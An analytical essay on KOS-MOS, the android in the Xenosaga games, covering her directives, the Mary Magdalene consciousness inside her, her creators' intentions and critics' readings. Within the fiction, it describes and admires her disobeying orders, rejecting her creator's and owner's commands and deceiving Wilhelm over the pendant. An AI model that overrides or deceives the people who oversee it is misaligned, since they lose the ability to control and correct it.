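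Wilhelm receives a report on all this. He remarks that KOS-MOS will protect Shion if the *Elsa*'s crew prove to be a threat, and the man in the scarlet cloak replies that they have made this "a priority over all her directives". Taken literally, this resolves the conflict in the database entry in Shion's favour. It also means that KOS-MOS protects Shion on orders from Vector's leadership. Shion may think of this as loyalty to her as KOS-MOS's creator, but Wilhelm could presumably have chosen someone else for KOS-MOS to protect.

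Vector's middle management knows much less. When the director of the First Division wants to send KOS-MOS to the Second Division, Shion talks him out of it by arguing that KOS-MOS is acting of her own accord. Shion is partly wrong, because KOS-MOS is following secret orders from people far above both Shion and the director.

The same problem arises in a later episode, when KOS-MOS seems to do her friends a favour. The Federation accuses the Kukai Foundation, the private organisation that employs the *Elsa*'s crew, of destroying the *Woglinde*. KOS-MOS's records can disprove this, but copying them requires one key from Vector and another from the government. Shion has neither, so she breaks company rules by entering KOS-MOS's mind to get them. KOS-MOS then releases the protection herself. She may have done this for Shion, but her owner, Wilhelm, had already told a politician allied with the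 Foundation that he was lending him KOS-MOS to help with the crisis, so she may have been doing what Wilhelm wanted.

### Proto Merkabah

At the end of Episode I, KOS-MOS stays behind when the party escapes from Proto Merkabah, the enormous plant where Joachim made MOMO. Shion can sense where she is, an ability the official guidebook lists among the game's unsolved mysteries. KOS-MOS then shields the *Elsa* as it descends to Second Miltia, despite being ordered not to.

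A fixed ranking of directives can easily explain this act, though it may look like affection, especially after the coldness of the scene with the pod. Shion is on the ship, so protecting her means protecting the ship, which also benefits everyone else aboard. Protecting Shion ranks above all other directives, so an order that would leave her in danger can't override it. The ranking also gives KOS-MOS no reason to preserve herself for her own sake. She had told Shion in the simulation that she felt no need to be sad about being switched off.

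The rescue is evidence against the idea that the mission comes first. KOS-MOS is one of the most highly classified parts of the Zohar Project, a secret programme run jointly by Vector and the Federation, and its leaders need her intact. By risking herself for the *Elsa*, she puts Shion's life ahead of the larger plan, although at the pod she had accepted a small risk to Shion for the plan's sake. The simplest rule that covers both cases is that she will tolerate a low probability of Shion's death but not a high one. Nobody in the game states this rule, although her list of priorities includes "probability".

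### When her eyes turn blue

Halfway through Episode I, a swarm of Gnosis is about to overwhelm the *Elsa*, and KOS-MOS climbs out onto the hull. Shion shouts at her to come back because she isn't equipped to fight so many. According to Xeno Series Wiki, KOS-MOS's normally red eyes turn blue, and she asks, "Shion... Will feeling pain... make me... complete?" Van Hecke words the question as "Will pain make me complete?", which means the same thing, and doesn't mention the eyes. Shion can't make contact with her, and the navigator, Hammer, blames the thin air. KOS-MOS may not have heard the order to return, so it would be unfair to count this as disobedience.

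Her abdomen then opens to reveal a cannon. She fires it, breaks the Gnosis apart and absorbs their remains into her body, and her eyes turn red again. Neither Shion nor Allen knew about this weapon, and Shion wonders whether it was what Kevin had wanted. Players unlock KOS-MOS's special attacks through emails granting her permission to use them, but the email for this attack, the X-Buster, arrives only after the party has reached the next ship, when she has already used it.

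The attack is easy to explain, because it saves Shion and could have been stored in one of Kevin's black boxes. The question is much harder to explain. It makes little sense as communication, because she was speaking where sound barely carried, and she had used a radio when she wanted to be heard from outside the same ship. It doesn't help her fight. It also implies that she thinks of herself as incomplete, which is odd for someone who had called herself just a weapon.

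In Episode II, KOS-MOS activates without a power supply, and her eyes are blue again. This is harder to explain than her awakening on the *Woglinde*. A hidden program or a remote command could have bypassed the block on starting herself, but either would still need energy to run. In Episode I, she stores energy in a condenser and has to recharge it from the *Elsa*'s generator after heavy fighting. A little leftover charge might explain brief activity, but it could hardly power a working battle android.

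### From the scrapyard to Kevin's return

KOS-MOS remains property, whatever is happening inside her. When Federation soldiers board the Foundation's ship in Episode I, their captain says she is seizing "Vector's materials" as evidence, and Shion realises that this includes KOS-MOS. Wilhelm lends her out as he might lend a warship. The laws that give Realians basic rights don't seem to cover her, and Shion has no more legal claim to her than any other employee.

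In Episode III, KOS-MOS's owners scrap her after a weapons test. She has saved the lives of most of her friends, and according to Xenosaga Wiki, they now need her to break through a sphere of energy that has trapped the *Elsa*. They go to Fifth Jerusalem, the Federation's capital, meet up with Shion, and break into a government compound to steal KOS-MOS from a scrapyard there.

She gets them through the sphere. Inside, they meet Virgil, whom Wilhelm has brought back as another of his cloaked servants, and then T-elos, an android meant to replace KOS-MOS. T-elos destroys KOS-MOS in a one-sided fight, even though, according to another article on Xenosaga Wiki, KOS-MOS can repair her own body, generate a protective shield and turn her arms into weapons. Her friends rebuild her.

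Kevin eventually returns and tries to command KOS-MOS, but she rejects his orders. He was the person most likely to have a hidden way to control her, and her friends may have removed any such control when they rebuilt her. She may also have begun to judge orders by who gives them and why. She showed no sign of this in Episode I, when she obeyed Vector's instructions and abandoned the pod.

But KOS-MOS might not have needed to change to refuse Kevin. If obeying him would put Shion in danger, the old rule about protecting Shion would be enough to stop KOS-MOS. Kevin was the man in the scarlet cloak who told Wilhelm that this rule came before all her other directives.

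## Is the mind that awakens in KOS-MOS her own?

When KOS-MOS rejects Kevin's orders, the decision may not be her own. Episode III reveals that Wilhelm and Kevin built her to house the consciousness of Mary Magdalene, who died about six thousand years before the games. KOS-MOS's blue eyes are a sign that Mary is waking. This makes it doubtful that the trilogy is about a machine coming to life. Yet KOS-MOS ends the story by refusing Mary's name, and Kevin considers her a failure because the mind that woke was not the one he wanted. Her mind most likely began as Mary's and became her own. If so, she is a person in her own right, but she doesn't show that a machine could become one without starting from a human mind.

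### Why Wilhelm needs Mary

Wilhelm's plan depends on how the universe works in these games. According to Jinx's *Xenosaga Episode III Official Perfect Guide English Translation*, everything extends into two overlapping domains. Human bodies are in the real-number domain, which people can perceive, and "consciousness and heart" are in the imaginary-number domain, which they can't. Nothing separates consciousnesses there, so each directly senses all the others, including their malice. Some fear this and withdraw. The guide compares them to a group of ten people that stops being a group once nine have left. If too many withdraw, the imaginary domain scatters and the physical universe is lost too.

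Wilhelm is really the guardian of this universe. His remedy is to send time back to its origin so that everyone relives the same history. The games call this eternal recurrence, after Nietzsche's thought experiment about living the same life over and over. Wilhelm has apparently done it several times already, using a machine named Zarathustra. Only Mary can trigger it, and according to Xenosaga Wiki, she needs Shion to give her access.

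According to Xenosaga Wiki's *Mary Magdalene*, Mary was a follower of Jesus on Earth, along with Yeshua, who is still alive and now goes by chaos. Yeshua held a power called Anima, a failsafe that would destroy this universe to protect a larger whole. Mary held Animus, which could control Anima. To prevent the destruction, she divided Anima into twelve vessels, which killed her. Before she died, she watched her closest companion, an earlier incarnation of Shion, die and had no power left to save her. Mary's consciousness scattered through the imaginary domain, where humans later built the U.M.N., their communication and travel network.

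The games' encyclopedia entry from Episode III, reprinted in Xeno Series Wiki's *Mary Magdalene*, calls Mary the Messiah's partner "in this story" but adds that it is unknown whether she is the historical Mary Magdalene.

Mary's followers hid her body at Rennes-le-Château, where Wilhelm couldn't reach it, so he had Kevin design an artificial one. They hoped to gather Mary's consciousness through KOS-MOS's connection to the U.M.N. and let it wake gradually as she and Shion grew closer. Kevin staged his own death partly to strengthen this bond, since it left KOS-MOS as Shion's only link to him. Shion's team believed they were building a weapon against the Gnosis. Vector's stated ambition was a completely man-made AI, but Wilhelm, its founder, wanted KOS-MOS to house Mary's existing consciousness.

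The arrangement is also killing Shion. Xenosaga Wiki's *KOS-MOS* explains that KOS-MOS draws her energy from U-DO, using the Zohar as a door, and that Shion reacts to U-DO and loses some of her life force whenever KOS-MOS uses her abilities, even to save Shion.

### T-elos and the merging

In Episode III, Rennes-le-Château reappears in space and Wilhelm finally gets Mary's body. By then he fears that Mary's consciousness has changed inside KOS-MOS, so he orders a "clean" vessel made from the body. This is T-elos, whose name is Greek for "end" or "purpose". Her task is to destroy KOS-MOS, absorb Mary's will and wake as the true Mary. Wilhelm's fear is an early sign that KOS-MOS is more than a container, because a mere container shouldn't change the consciousness inside it.

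The androids KOS-MOS and T-elos first fight near Mary's tomb. KOS-MOS lands only one attack and fails to deflect T-elos's phase transfer cannon, a powerful beam weapon. T-elos ends the fight by driving a heel through her chest. Shion screams at T-elos to stop, her pendant glows, and Mary briefly wakes in KOS-MOS. Shion and her friends then find themselves on Miltia fifteen years earlier, just before it disappeared.

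There, Shion copies the basic theory of KOS-MOS from the younger Kevin's computer, and her friends use it to build the fourth version of KOS-MOS. But according to Xenosaga Wiki's *Xenosaga Episode III*, they later realise they had entered Shion's subconscious, not the past. The KOS-MOS who defies Wilhelm is therefore built from a design that Shion found in her own mind. It is unclear how the design got there. Shion may have picked it up from Kevin, since consciousnesses in this universe aren't separate, but this is a guess.

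Before the second fight, beneath the planet Michtam, Shion collapses and has a vision of Mary's coffin. She sees Mary weeping over a body, probably that of Shion's earlier self, and embraces her. Shion calls Mary KOS-MOS, says they have both lost sight of themselves, and suggests looking for the answers together. In a trailer for the game, Shion opened the coffin and found KOS-MOS inside. The finished game shows Mary, so the developers seem to have hesitated over how far to treat the two as one person.

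When Shion wakes, KOS-MOS is beside her with blue eyes. T-elos arrives and explains what they both are. KOS-MOS says she doesn't know what will come of "becoming the true Mary", but that she will stop T-elos if T-elos's existence harms her friends. This time she deflects the cannon shot with one hand. When a second, stronger shot comes, she fires her own cannon, which encases T-elos in a globe. She shatters the globe with a knife, then kneels and takes T-elos in her arms. T-elos dissolves into particles, and KOS-MOS absorbs them.

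Mary's body and consciousness are now together, as Wilhelm wanted. But KOS-MOS tells Shion, "I am Mary, and at the same time, I am not Mary." She reminds Shion of Shion's own remark that the heart changes from one moment to the next.

T-elos may be a better example than KOS-MOS in discussions of whether an android can have a mind, but she gets little attention. KOS-MOS had Mary's consciousness, so whatever mind T-elos had before the merging was presumably not Mary's. Yet T-elos could explain her purpose and fight for it. She isn't a clear example either, because she was partly made of human remains and the games don't explain what these contributed to her thinking.

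### The refusal and the ending

After the merging, Shion briefly sides with Kevin, who starts torturing Allen. KOS-MOS protects Allen and says that Wilhelm's will is irrelevant to her. She asks Shion whether she really wants to betray everyone, and whether it doesn't make her sad. Shion had asked KOS-MOS much the same thing in the simulation in Episode I.

Wilhelm is waiting with Zarathustra. He tortures Shion to get Mary's cooperation. KOS-MOS can't disobey him at first, and to keep Shion from suffering forever, she agrees to give him the pendant he needs, but destroys it instead. Her eyes turn from blue to red, and she says that her name is not Mary but KOS-MOS. Wilhelm tries to change her mind by pointing out that without the recurrence even Yeshua will die.

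He has a point, since destroying the pendant does nothing to stop the universe from falling apart. After the party defeats Zarathustra, chaos tries a different solution. He sets out with Nephilim, a girl who has appeared to Shion in visions, and a boy named Abel to lead the troubled spirits of the Gnosis back to Earth. KOS-MOS returns Anima to chaos, passes her own power to Nephilim and stays behind to guard them. She promises Shion that they will meet again and asks her not to be sad.

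Shion's brother Jin comes back to help KOS-MOS hold off the Gnosis that don't want to leave, and dies fighting them. When a Gnosis the size of a ship attacks, KOS-MOS charges her cannon, leaps inside the Gnosis and blows it up. Her last words before this, meant for Shion, are that she failed to protect her "back then" but will succeed this time. In the final scene she drifts towards Earth, missing her right arm and both legs. She hears chaos say that the universe apparently still needs them and that she should sleep until then.

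### Did a machine grow a will, or did Mary wake up?

The best reason to think that KOS-MOS has a will of her own is that she becomes someone her makers didn't want. Wilhelm worked hard to obtain the original Mary, but Kevin, who knew the design better than anyone, says the result was something else. Mary had once hoped to save the universe with Zarathustra, and in earlier cycles she apparently helped Wilhelm reset time. If she now refuses to help him, the most likely explanation is her life as KOS-MOS. Her red eyes also support this, because they belong to the android rather than to Mary.

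Her attachment to Shion is weaker evidence of a mind of her own than it looks, because Wilhelm and Kevin encouraged it in order to wake Mary, who had been devoted to Shion's earlier self. The same attachment in an ordinary machine might well suggest that it was developing a mind. Wilhelm and Kevin, however, expected the bond to deepen, and only its result went against them.

There is also good evidence that the mind is Mary's. KOS-MOS regrets failing Shion. That makes little sense as a memory of her own, since she had kept Shion alive through three games, but it fits the death that Mary witnessed. Near the end of Episode I, KOS-MOS tells chaos, "Relinquish your pain, unto me," and he recognises the words as something Mary once said to him. KOS-MOS also keeps Mary's power after giving up Mary's name.

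The Perfect Guide, as paraphrased by Xenosaga Wiki, states that Mary's spirit is KOS-MOS's spirit, that Mary's consciousness is one with KOS-MOS, and that only the power of Animus passed to Nephilim. This seems to support the view that the mind is Mary's, but the wiki doesn't quote the guide, and its article on Mary says that the games leave open whether she still resides in KOS-MOS. The paraphrase "Mary's spirit is KOS-MOS's spirit" could also mean either that KOS-MOS never had any other mind or that two minds merged into one. The wiki's editors suggest that Mary's consciousness changed and that KOS-MOS then rejected her previous identity. On that view, she can refuse the name without denying that she was once Mary, because she is refusing to remain that person.

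It doesn't follow that KOS-MOS is only a container. If human consciousness belongs to the imaginary domain, as the guide says, a human body is a container in much the same sense. Shion is a reincarnation too, but nobody concludes that her choices belong to a woman who died six thousand years ago. According to Xenosaga Wiki, the Episode III database describes Mary's transformation into KOS-MOS as fundamentally analogous to Sakura's transformation into MOMO. MOMO has the dead Sakura's face, but the games still treat her as her own person, so the comparison supports the view that KOS-MOS is her own person too.

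It is harder to tell what the machine contributed. KOS-MOS may never run without Mary at any point in the story, since even the faint pulse that Kevin noticed could have been Mary's, so a player can't tell what the hardware and software would have become by themselves. It also isn't obvious that Mary's soul is human, because she is the incarnation of a cosmic power and appeared as an adult, without having been a child. KOS-MOS's story is decent evidence that, in this universe, a mind can live in a machine and change there, but it does little to show that engineers could make a mind.

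### What the creators wanted

In Siliconera's *Soraya Saga On Xenogears And Xenosaga* (2010), Soraya Saga called KOS-MOS the "brain daughter" of her husband, Tetsuya Takahashi. The couple tended to write human characters as a strong will in fragile flesh, and wanted KOS-MOS to complement those characters as "the delicate pieces of soul in an unbreakable vessel". The plural "pieces" suits Mary's scattered consciousness, though Saga doesn't mention Mary. Saga also said they couldn't fully show KOS-MOS's background in the games and it "must be left veiled for now". She left the series before Episode III, so that game's answer may differ slightly from the one she had in mind.

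Takahashi was blunter in a 2022 conversation about KOS-MOS with Koichi Mugitani (CHOCO), the artist who designed her body. In Xenogears Xenosaga Study Guide's fan translation, *KOS-MOSFIX Tetsuya Takahashi interview*, he says that the fourth version is probably the fans' favourite but the furthest from his own conception. He says she was becoming too human-like for a vessel of Mary's soul. "A vessel is a vessel," he says, and people shouldn't be fooled into thinking it is anything more.

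Takahashi is discussing how KOS-MOS looks here. He comes close to saying that Mary is the only person there, but one can agree that a body is just a body without deciding whose mind is in it. He had also handed the series to a younger team, and he says the fourth version reflected the team's consensus, so the KOS-MOS who refuses Mary's name may be more their character than his.

Yasunori Mitsuda, the composer of Episode I, gave KOS-MOS feelings partly by accident. Xenogears Xenosaga Study Guide's *Xenosaga Episode I -Official Design Materials- (Part 2)* includes his interview from the official design book of 2002. Takahashi had told him, in a crude comparison, that KOS-MOS was "like an autistic girl", so Mitsuda assumed that she was human. When he learned that she was a robot, he still decided to portray "something like a secret sadness within her". He also wrote the themes of Shion, KOS-MOS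 and Nephilim so that their phrases could connect, although they sound like separate pieces. Four years later, in Episode III, Shion finds KOS-MOS's sadness in Mary. There is no sign that Mitsuda knew about this in advance, but players of Episode I could already hear sadness in the music while KOS-MOS denied that she needed to be sad.

### Her body and who it was for

In the story, Kevin gives KOS-MOS a female body because he thinks men are "capable of nothing but destruction and conquest". He wants her to symbolise hope and healing, and a woman's body would also suit Mary. The game's designers had other reasons. Mugitani recalls that Takahashi asked him for something like a "robo girl in a bondage-type outfit", and asks whether the plot needed this or it was just the director's fetish. Takahashi replies that he had convictions about the character but decided to follow the market and go to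 an extreme. He thinks he gave Mugitani pictures of one of his favourite adult film actresses.

He himself wanted something much less comfortable, with every version of KOS-MOS resembling the work of Hans Bellmer, a German artist who built and photographed life-size jointed dolls of girls in the 1930s. Only the Archetype ended up in that style. *Interview with Tetsuya Takahashi from KOS-MOSFIX has been added* (2022), from the fan-run Xenogears Xenosaga Study Guide, calls the compromise regrettable and argues that a creepier KOS-MOS would have suited the dark setting better. Bellmer's dolls have sexual content too, and he often posed them dismembered. But they make it uncomfortable to look at a body that someone has assembled for use, while the design in the games mostly invites the player to enjoy it.

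The second version had clear sections filled with a gel that worked like artificial muscle. It is Takahashi's favorite after the Archetype, but a badly mass-produced figure of it became a joke among collectors. The third was a milder design meant to win back a wider audience. KOS-MOS's face was easier to handle than her body. The modellers of Episode I say her expressions were easy, while Shion needed far more expressions than the other main characters.

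All this weakens the story's case for her. Players are supposed to accept that KOS-MOS doesn't exist for other people's use, but her designers shaped her body to please the audience, much as the companies in the games shape Realians for their customers. Xenosaga Wiki opens its article on her with her line "I do not exist for your pleasure," which fits the character but not the way she was designed. The outfit doesn't make her refusal of Wilhelm any less her own, but it makes it easier for players to admire her as an object and overlook what that refusal means.

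### The critics

In *100 Greatest Video Game Characters* (2017), Robert Mejia thinks KOS-MOS stands out because she raises the question of whether a robot can have a soul. He reads her story as being about posthumanism, the idea that technology could let people exceed ordinary human limits. KOS-MOS is stronger and more logical than any human, but this doesn't make her a better one. She learns the value of human life only from the soul inside her, so in his view posthuman perfection depends on "being infected with human imperfection".

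This fits the KOS-MOS who shot Virgil over a fraction of a percent of attack power and later protects Allen. "Infected" is also apt, because the soul comes from outside and she never asked for it. But in Mejia's account, the influence runs mostly one way. Mary also changes and turns down a plan she had apparently gone along with before, and perhaps she needed KOS-MOS's stubbornness to do so.

*Playing with the Past* (2013), a collection edited by Matthew Wilhelm Kapell and Andrew B.R. Elliott, includes a reading of KOS-MOS and T-elos through Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that generally saw the material world as a trap for the spirit. On this reading, T-elos has the passion, pride and anger that come with a biological body, while KOS-MOS has grown calm and thoughtful. Mary Magdalene is physically closer to T-elos but chooses KOS-MOS, rejecting the flesh to strengthen her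 soul. The book calls the outcome a "radical reinterpretation of Christian myth", in which Mary is the one who rises again to protect the universe.

The games suggest this kind of reading, notably by naming their monsters Gnosis, and it explains why Mary would prefer the body that isn't hers. The end of the fight fits it less well, because KOS-MOS doesn't leave the flesh behind. She holds T-elos and absorbs her, and afterwards she tells Allen that she can feel his pain. She then wins her last battle by throwing her physical body at the enemy.

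Tyler Trosper of RPGFan starts from a more familiar pattern, the stoic android who learns to be human. He thinks KOS-MOS's journey sets her apart from others of the type, particularly because her emotions make her more powerful, and he considers her relationship with Shion crucial to her growth. Most players probably experience the trilogy this way, since they spend two games watching her with Shion before anyone explains about Mary. That explanation weakens this reading a little. KOS-MOS's power rises with her emotions because both come from Mary, so her strength doesn't show how much she has learned. Her use of Shion's question about sadness is better evidence. The question meant nothing to her in the simulation, but she later uses it to bring Shion back from Kevin.
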